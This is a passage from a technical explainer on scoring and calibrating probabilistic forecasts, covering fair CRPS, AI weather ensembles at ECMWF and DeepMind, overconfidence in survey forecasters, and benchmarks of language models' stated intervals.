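The fair score for a pair of members is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. For a larger ensemble, it is the average of these scores over all pairs. For the earlier ensemble of 2, 4 and 9 with an outcome of 5, the pairs score 1, 0 and 0, so the fair CRPS is 0.33, compared with a standard CRPS of 1.11.

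The correction is essential in training, where every extra member takes more memory and time. Suppose the true outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and a model can adjust the standard deviation of the distribution from which it draws its members. The table shows the standard deviation that minimizes each expected score.

| Members used in training | Standard CRPS | Almost fair CRPS | Fair CRPS |
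|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1 |

*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) introduced the almost fair score to fix a weakness in the fair score. If every ensemble member but one equals the outcome exactly, the last member can take any value and the fair score is still zero. Training with low-precision numbers makes such ties more likely. The almost fair score therefore combines 95% of the fair score with 5% of the standard one, so a stray member always worsens the score. This introduces a slight bias towards narrow ensembles.

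The standard score is still the right one for a user who will treat the 50 members as the whole forecast, since the limited ensemble size does make that user's forecast worse. The fair score measures the quality of the distribution the members are drawn from.

### Learned weather ensembles

Lang and colleagues at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trained a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere and a set of random numbers and returns the state six hours later. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast, and different random numbers give different ensemble members. In training, the network runs two or four members from the same starting state, and the loss compares them with the historical record at every grid point. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), is the usual standard of comparison.

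The comparison used 50-member ensembles from both systems between February and September 2024. The network's CRPS was typically 5% to 20% lower for variables such as wind and pressure patterns in the lower and middle atmosphere. It did worse in the stratosphere, which had little weight in the training loss. Its rain forecasts were better for about eight days and worse towards day 15.

The learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, went into operation on 1 July 2025 alongside the physics-based one. ECMWF reported gains of up to 20%, including for surface temperature, although AIFS ENS has a coarser grid, with a spacing of 31 km compared with 9 km.

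*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, called functional generative networks. Four separately trained networks each supply a quarter of the ensemble members, to represent uncertainty about the model itself. Within each network, 32 random numbers perturb the whole computation at each step. The training loss is the fair CRPS, computed from two members.

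They tested it on 2023 against GenCast, DeepMind's earlier ensemble model, which had itself outperformed the physics-based ensemble. On average, the CRPS was 6.5% lower and the root mean squared error of the ensemble mean was 5.8% lower. As at Stateline, most of the gain seems to come from a more accurate ensemble mean. For extreme heat, beyond the 99.99% quantile of the local climate, the two models were equally useful for decisions. For extreme wind, the new model was more useful.

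The loss scores each location separately, so it doesn't reward correct correlations between locations, but the forecasts capture them anyway. The CRPS for regional averages was 8.7% lower than GenCast's, and three-day forecasts of cyclone tracks were about as accurate as GenCast's two-day ones. Alet and colleagues suggest that 32 random numbers cannot produce independent noise at millions of grid points, so the easiest way to get every location right is to learn how locations vary together, though they don't guarantee that this will happen. Some forecasts show faint honeycomb patterns, and one of the trained networks was unstable and had to be replaced.

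The method has also spread because it is fast. Diffusion models such as GenCast refine each forecast step many times, while a network trained on the CRPS needs one pass per step. DeepMind's CRPS-trained model is larger than GenCast but makes a forecast eight times faster. In *Swift*, Stock, Arcomano and Kotamarthi (2025) fine-tuned a different kind of one-pass model on the two-member fair CRPS. It ran 39 times faster than their diffusion baselines, with skill comparable to the physics-based ensemble.

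### A comparison at weather stations

ECMWF's physics-based ensemble still outperforms its AI ensemble in some comparisons. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared both ensembles' operational forecasts with wind speeds measured at 9,246 stations from July to November 2025. The raw physics-based forecasts were substantially better at every range from 1 to 15 days.

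Lang and colleagues had also used station data and found their network ahead for most surface variables. The periods, stations and model versions differ, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. The coarser grid is a plausible cause, since wind near the ground depends on local terrain.

Kocsis and Baran then corrected both ensembles in two ways. EMOS fitted a normal distribution cut off at zero, with four coefficients, and quantile regression fitted 50 separate quantile curves without assuming a distribution family. Both corrections improved both ensembles and removed most of the gap between them. The remaining gap was mostly significant only at short range, where the physics-based forecasts still did better. So much of the raw difference must have been systematic error that a few coefficients can fix.

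Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which uses a four-coefficient formula, beat quantile regression on most measures, especially at short range. EMOS was the better choice with only five months of data, even though wind speeds don't exactly follow the distribution it assumes.

ECMWF has since replaced the tested version of AIFS ENS. According to ECMWF, the second version, in service since 12 May 2026, uses a loss that works at several spatial scales instead of the almost fair CRPS. AIFS ENS still starts its forecasts from the physics-based system's analysis of the current weather, and the old version did worse with the upgraded system's analysis, so ECMWF had to upgrade both systems on the same day.

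### Spread against error

If an ensemble's $M$ members and the outcome come from the same distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/M)$. With 50 members, the average ensemble variance should therefore nearly equal the mean squared error. Alet and colleagues report that the ratio of the two is close to 1 at all forecast ranges for DeepMind's model.

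Lang and colleagues found that ECMWF's learned ensemble was too wide outside the tropics, with more spread than error, particularly for the pressure pattern in the middle atmosphere. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) reports the same problem for wind at that level, at short range and in all regions. The likely cause is that the learned ensemble starts from the same perturbed states as the physics-based one, and ECMWF sized those perturbations for the physics-based model's larger errors. ECMWF lists the problem among the system's known issues and is looking into rescaling the perturbations.

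The CRPS is not very sensitive to this fault. A normal forecast that is 20% too wide has an expected CRPS only about 1% worse than the best possible, compared with gains of 5% to 20% from a better centre. The fault matters much more to someone who uses the 1% quantile, so evaluators should compare the forecast's spread with its error as well as checking the score.

An ensemble's average variance can match its average squared error even if the ensemble isn't wider on days when errors tend to be larger. To check whether it is, analysts plot squared error against ensemble variance and expect a slope of 1. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) reports that small ensembles flatten this slope even when the model is perfect, because the variance of a few members is a noisy estimate of the true variance.

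For the calm and volatile cases, with variances of 1 and 9, a perfect ensemble gives a slope of 0.91 with 51 members, 0.66 with 11 and 0.44 with five. The same noise may help explain why EMOS made so little use of the spread of its five-run ensemble. In ECMWF's forecasts for several weeks ahead, slopes differed significantly from the values expected from the limited ensemble size over only about 15% of the globe.

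### How much data a changing spread needs

A rough calculation shows when a formula for the spread improves forecasts enough to justify its extra coefficients. If a forecaster gets the standard deviation wrong by a small fraction $\delta$, the expected CRPS rises by a fraction of about $\delta^2/4$. The expected loss at a quantile $z$ standard deviations from the mean rises by a fraction of about $z^2\delta^2/2$, which at the 1% quantile is about 11 times the fractional rise in CRPS.

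Suppose the true standard deviation varies by a typical fraction $v$ around its average. A constant spread then makes an error of about $v$. A correct formula for $\log\sigma$ with $k$ coefficients, fitted by maximum likelihood to $n$ independent normal outcomes, makes an average squared error of about $k/2n$. The constant has one coefficient of its own to estimate, so the formula wins when

$$n > \frac{k - 1}{2v^2}.$$

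The score cancels out, so the answer is the same for the CRPS and the tail quantiles, and only the size of the gain differs.

| Typical variation in spread | Cases needed with 10 coefficients | Cases needed with 100 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450 | 4,950 |
| 22% | 93 | 1,020 |
| 50% | 18 | 198 |

These figures are minimums because they assume that the predictors explain all the variation in the spread, that the mean is known and that the cases are independent. Hourly wind speeds and readings from neighbouring weather stations are not independent. The French demand model could support a detailed formula because it had years of data and a spread that followed the season and the weather. A shop with 60 days of sales for one product probably can't, and would do better to estimate the spread from similar products.

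## Distributions given by people and by language models

A forecaster with too little data can't fit a formula for the spread, and for a one-off question there may be no data to fit. The distribution then has to come from the judgement of a person or, increasingly, a language model. Analysts can check and score these distributions like any others, because the PIT, coverage and proper scores use only the stated distribution and the outcome.

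### Asking for a distribution

Few people can write down a probability density, so those who elicit forecasts ask for something easier. The simplest request is for an interval with, for example, a 90% chance of containing the answer. Asking for several quantiles gives more detail. An expert can also sketch a curve, and the questioner then reads quantiles off it.

Economic surveys mostly ask forecasters to assign probabilities to bins. Every quarter the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks the members of its Survey of Professional Forecasters to divide 100% among ranges of growth and inflation. In May 2024 they gave, on average, a 40% probability that core inflation that year would be between 2.5% and 2.9%, according to *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post by the economist Marco Del Negro on the New York Fed blog Liberty Street Economics. The European Central Bank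 runs a similar survey with about 60 respondents, who base their distributions mostly on judgement, according to *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024).

A few stated quantiles are enough to produce a full distribution. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, elicited distributions from language models, and one version of their instructions contains a specimen answer for the average home price in a city. It gives five quantiles, which convert as follows:

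1. Choose a family. Prices are positive and usually skewed to the right, so a lognormal distribution is a natural choice. The logarithm of the price is then normal, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$.
2. Take the logarithm of each stated quantile $r_q$. If the family is right, $\log r_q = m + s z_q$, where $z_q$ is the $q$-quantile of $N(0,1)$.
3. Fit this straight line by least squares. The five values of $z_q$ add up to zero, so

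$$m = \frac15\sum_q \log r_q = 6.062, \qquad s = \frac{\sum_q z_q \log r_q}{\sum_q z_q^2} = 0.273 .$$

| Level | Stated price (thousands of dollars) | Fitted lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 280 | 274 |
| 25% | 350 | 357 |
| 50% | 420 | 429 |
| 75% | 520 | 516 |
| 95% | 680 | 673 |

The fitted distribution gives an 11% chance of an average price above 600 and a 99% quantile of 810, neither of which was in the original answer. The questioner should show figures like these to the expert, who can revise the quantiles if the figures seem absurd.

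Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026, *Is Capability a Liability?*) join the stated quantiles with straight lines instead. This matches the quantiles exactly without choosing a distribution family, but it puts the chance of a price above 600 at 15% and also needs an assumption about prices beyond the outermost quantiles.

To turn bin probabilities into a full distribution, Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts*, add them up to get the cumulative probability at each bin edge. They then fit a normal or skewed $t$ distribution by minimizing the squared differences at those edges. The survey's outermost bins are open-ended, so the chosen family determines how probability is spread within them. On average, the skewed $t$ improved little on the normal, although it fitted better during the 2008–09 recession.

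### How people judge their own uncertainty

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024) report in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* that overconfidence is widespread in the distributions people state, and that people's 90% intervals contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. Expertise doesn't prevent this. Moore, one of the co-authors, describes a study in which American chief financial officers gave 80% ranges for stock market returns, and fewer than a third of the returns fell inside them.

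Professional economic forecasters are also overconfident. The Irish Times' *professional forecasters cant forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 forecasts from the Philadelphia survey since 1968. The forecasters gave themselves a 53% chance of being right but were right 23% of the time. When they claimed to be certain, they were right two times in three.

Forecasters understate or overstate their uncertainty depending on how far ahead they look. The survey covers the current and next calendar years, so the horizon for a given target year shrinks from eight quarters to one. Using data for 1982 to 2022, Del Negro divided each forecaster's squared error by the variance the forecaster had stated. This ratio should average 1 if the stated variances are accurate. It averaged between 2 and 4 for horizons of one to two years, and below 1 for horizons under a year.

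If errors were normal, 90% intervals would cover 76% of outcomes at twice the stated variance and 59% at four times. The estimated ratios of actual to stated variance are imprecise. For growth, they were significantly above 1 only at the longest horizons, and for inflation they were never significantly different from 1.

A second post, Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024), examines whether forecasters' errors tend to be larger when they state a wider spread. Del Negro regressed the logarithm of the absolute error on the logarithm of the stated standard deviation. A slope of 1 means errors tend to double when the stated spread doubles. If the slope is 0, the stated spread does not help predict the size of the error.

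For growth, the slope was close to 0 and not significantly different from 0 beyond five quarters. For inflation, it was 0.2 to 0.5 at long horizons. At three quarters or less, neither slope differed significantly from 1. Forecasters seem to know whether the present is turbulent but can't predict whether the following year will be. Their average stated uncertainty about next year's inflation barely rose between 2020 and 2022, even though inflation errors then grew sharply.

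### A survey whose intervals were too wide

Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, averaged the probabilities given by all members of the Philadelphia survey and took 80% intervals from the result. They compared these with intervals made from the survey's average point forecasts and past errors.

The error record is thin at any single horizon, so they pooled all horizons. One of their three models makes the standard deviation of the error an S-shaped function of $h$, the number of weeks to the end of the target year:

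$$\sigma_h = \frac{\theta_1}{1 + e^{-(h - \theta_2)/\theta_3}} .$$

Uncertainty is low near the end of the year, rises most steeply around $h = \theta_2$, and levels off at $\theta_1$. The table shows the average of the three models over 320 forecasts for each variable.

| Variable and method | Coverage of 80% intervals | Average width (points) | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, survey probabilities | 85.9% | 2.97 | 4.48 |
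| GDP growth, past errors | 76.9% | 2.26 | 4.07 |
| Inflation, survey probabilities | 85.9% | 2.25 | 3.35 |
| Inflation, past errors | 78.4% | 1.25 | 2.66 |

The survey's intervals were too wide, especially at short horizons. This is consistent with individual members being overconfident, because averaging their distributions adds their disagreement to their stated uncertainty. Members also overstate their uncertainty in the last few quarters. When Krüger and Plett averaged quantiles instead of probabilities, the intervals became narrower and covered fewer outcomes, but the interval score hardly changed.

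To predict a given year, Krüger and Plett fitted the error-based method to all the other years, including later ones, so it used data that the forecasters didn't have. Its lead over them for inflation at short horizons was significant under every version of the test, but its lead for growth was less secure.

Economic forecasts need a stated spread because their uncertainty can depend heavily on how far ahead they look. In mid-September, a typical 80% interval for German growth is ±0.34 percentage points for the current year and ±2.01 for the next. Institutions usually publish the two point forecasts side by side without either interval.

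Central banks are an exception. Many publish fan charts, which show the forecast as shaded bands that usually widen with the horizon. The Bank of England pioneered this format in the 1990s. In the check described earlier, Gneiting and Resin found that the Bank's inflation forecasts, like those of the American survey's members, were weak at horizons of a year or more.

### Language models on questions from the news

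Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, tested 11 language models on 1,000 numerical questions about business, politics, transport, sport and other subjects. The answers came out between September 2025 and January 2026, after all the models' training data ended. In the main test, a model could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 before giving a 90% interval.

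No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. The standard error for 1,000 independent questions is about 1.3 points, so chance can't explain the shortfall, though it could explain some of the differences between closely ranked models.

These figures may overstate the models' forecasting ability, because some questions required little foresight. One of the three sample questions asks how much annual climate finance rich countries have promised by 2035. They agreed on that figure, \$300 billion, in November 2024. Another asks for the death toll of an air crash that happened in June 2025.

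Coverage was lowest for large quantities. Most models had coverage above 80% for answers between 1 and 10, but for answers above 100,000 most were below 65% and several were below 50%.

The models gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, but the relationship varied a lot between models. The test also exaggerates the relationship because Qin and Andriushchenko divide both the width and the error by the true answer, so a question with an unexpectedly small answer gets a large value for both.

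Some settings made a difference:

- Naming the 90% level in the instructions, instead of leaving the model to choose its own, raised coverage from 68% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 67% to 74% for Claude Opus 4.6.
- More reasoning raised coverage from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 but did nothing for GPT-5.1, which was at 77% with low effort and 76% with high. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), which covers estimates with 95% intervals, likewise found that larger models do better but that extra reasoning doesn't always help.
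- Searching for articles helped the weaker models most.

### Scoring answers of very different sizes

An average of ordinary interval scores can depend almost entirely on the questions with the largest numbers, because the score includes the interval's width. For example, an interval from 2 to 4 for a percentage has a width of 2, while an interval from 2 million to 4 million for a city's population has a width of 2 million.

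Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of both endpoints and of the outcome before computing the interval score. Both intervals then have a width of $\log 4 - \log 2 = 0.69$. The penalty for a miss depends on the ratio between the outcome and the nearer endpoint, so missing by a factor of ten adds the same penalty in either direction. The logarithm preserves order, so the 5% quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 5% quantile, and the score stays proper.

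The logarithm has drawbacks too. It is undefined for zero and negative outcomes, such as a fall in GDP. It also magnifies differences between fractions close to zero, where several models scored badly. And it only partly limits the effect of large errors on the average. A model that answers in single units instead of millions can miss by a factor of a million, which adds a penalty of $20 \times \log 10^6 = 276$ for a 90% interval. One such mistake adds 0.28 to the average over 1,000 questions, and good models average about 7.

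### When growth stops

Merrill and colleagues tested whether more capable models give better distributions by comparing up to 30 models, ranked by their results on standard benchmarks. They asked each model for five quantiles and scored them with the CRPS. In the table, a positive rank correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

| Series | Rank correlation between capability and forecast quality |
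|---|---|
| Strategy game, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemic that grows exponentially, then declines | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth, then a crash | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 36 months from December 2005 | −0.67 |
| US measles 1928–1962, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

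The negative results come from series whose growth accelerates and may then reverse. The more capable models detected the exponential growth and extended it further, which raised their 90% quantiles while their 10% quantiles did not change. When growth stopped, the high quantiles were far above the outcome.

A score at a single threshold does not capture this. Suppose the outcome is 100, and two forecasters put their 90% quantiles at 1,000 and 10,000. Their quantile losses are 90 and 990. If both give the same probability to an outcome above 200, they get the same Brier score at that threshold. On yes-or-no questions like this about the strategy game, more capable models did better, with a rank correlation of +0.45. Merrill and colleagues note that existing tests of language models as forecasters mostly use such questions.

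Telling the models what the numbers represented sometimes helped. It raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39 for COVID-19 but didn't change it for 12 episodes of hyperinflation. In its reasoning about Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices, but it then followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high.

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because the growth had ended, so they selected by outcome, as in the forecaster's dilemma. The measles data avoid this problem because they include all 35 seasons before vaccination, but their correlation at 20 weeks is only just significant, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to −0.03. The CRPS is also in the units of the series, so it penalizes a forecast ten times too high far more than one ten times too low. On a logarithmic scale the two penalties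 would be equal, and the ranking of models might change.

### Estimates from background knowledge

Renda and colleagues tested estimates instead of forecasts. They computed 178 statistics from data on salaries, start-up companies and health, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes and a given cholesterol level. The statistics are so specific that their values are unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. Each model chose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and stated its parameters.

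The models' distributions were roughly as informative as five random observations from the data. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average of five observations in 74% of health questions but only 37% of salary questions. Still, using its distributions as a starting point and combining them with a sample gave a more accurate estimate than the sample alone in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the subject and sample size. The stated spread predicted the size of the error well for health but not reliably for the other two subjects. Asking for quantiles instead of parameters made no real difference.

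These models are now old, as are most of those in the other tests. Evidence on newer ones is limited, but the problem hasn't disappeared. *CausalDS* (2026) tests AI agents on data analysis, including 95% intervals for the effect of one variable on another. Every model was weakest at interval calibration, and GPT-6 Astra's intervals covered the true effect 46% of the time. A run contained at most 34 such tasks, and estimating an effect from supplied data differs from forecasting an event.

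Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models' stated confidence in their answers followed a pattern also seen in people. It was too high on average, most of all on hard tasks, and too low on the easiest ones.

### Feedback, combination and widening

Evidence that feedback reduces overconfidence is mixed. Forecasters in the Philadelphia survey are experienced and regularly learn the outcomes, yet they remain overconfident about the distant future. In a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament with thousands of participants, overconfidence was only about 3%, but those forecasters gave probabilities for events rather than whole distributions. For language models, Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using the logarithmic interval score as a training reward, but they haven't tested this.

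Averaging forecasters' distributions produces a wider distribution, which helps when the individuals are overconfident. The added variance equals the variance of the forecasters' stated centres. If every forecaster states a standard deviation of 1 and their centres have a standard deviation of 0.75, the averaged distribution has a standard deviation of 1.25. In the Philadelphia survey, this widening contributed to intervals that were too wide.

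Ganics and colleagues combine a survey's distributions for the current and next year into one for the next four quarters. They choose the weights that make past probability integral transform (PIT) values as uniform as possible. The combined distributions were well calibrated and competitive with distributions made from past errors.

A changing panel also causes a problem, which *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) studies in the European survey. Suppose two forecasters give distributions with the same centre but standard deviations of 1 and 2. The average of their distributions has a standard deviation of 1.58. If the second forecaster skips a round, the standard deviation falls to 1, although nothing has changed in the economy.

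Using past errors to widen intervals has the most direct support. In tests of numerical estimation, *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) found that models' 99% intervals covered the truth about 65% of the time. A conformal correction restored the coverage and halved the interval score. The next table gives the factor by which the half-width would have to change in each case if errors were normal and centred on the interval.

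| Forecasts | Stated level | Actual coverage | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's intervals, worst results | 90% | 50% | 2.4 |
| Finance chiefs, stock returns | 80% | under 33% | 3 or more |
| Philadelphia survey, averaged | 80% | 86% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, news questions | 90% | 79% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, news questions | 90% | 62% | 1.9 |
| Language models, numerical estimation | 99% | 65% | 2.8 |
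| GPT-6 Astra, effects in data | 95% | 46% | 3.2 |

The factors differ too much for a general rule, so a forecaster has to estimate the factor for each person or model from their record. The assumption of a normal distribution is also rough. *CausalDS* describes GPT-6 Astra's intervals as only somewhat too tight. Many of the misses were therefore probably narrow, and a factor of 3.2 may be too large.

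A single factor also doesn't correct the differences between cases, as with the calm and volatile cases. On the news questions, a factor that was right on average would make intervals too wide for small quantities and leave them too narrow for large ones. A set of 1,000 past questions is large enough to estimate a separate factor for each range of magnitudes.

Rescaling a forecaster's stated spread keeps useful information if the spread tends to be wider when the error is larger. This holds for the Philadelphia survey's forecasts up to three quarters ahead. It doesn't hold for growth more than five quarters ahead, where the stated spread can be replaced with one based only on past errors and the horizon without losing information.

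In *LEAP* (2026), a language model supplies the centre of the distribution for each piece of evidence, and a fixed table sets the spread according to the type of evidence, regardless of the confidence the model reports. When *LEAP* has a prior distribution estimated from data, it also discards any answer more than four standard deviations from the prior's mean, because such answers usually come from unit errors or outdated figures.
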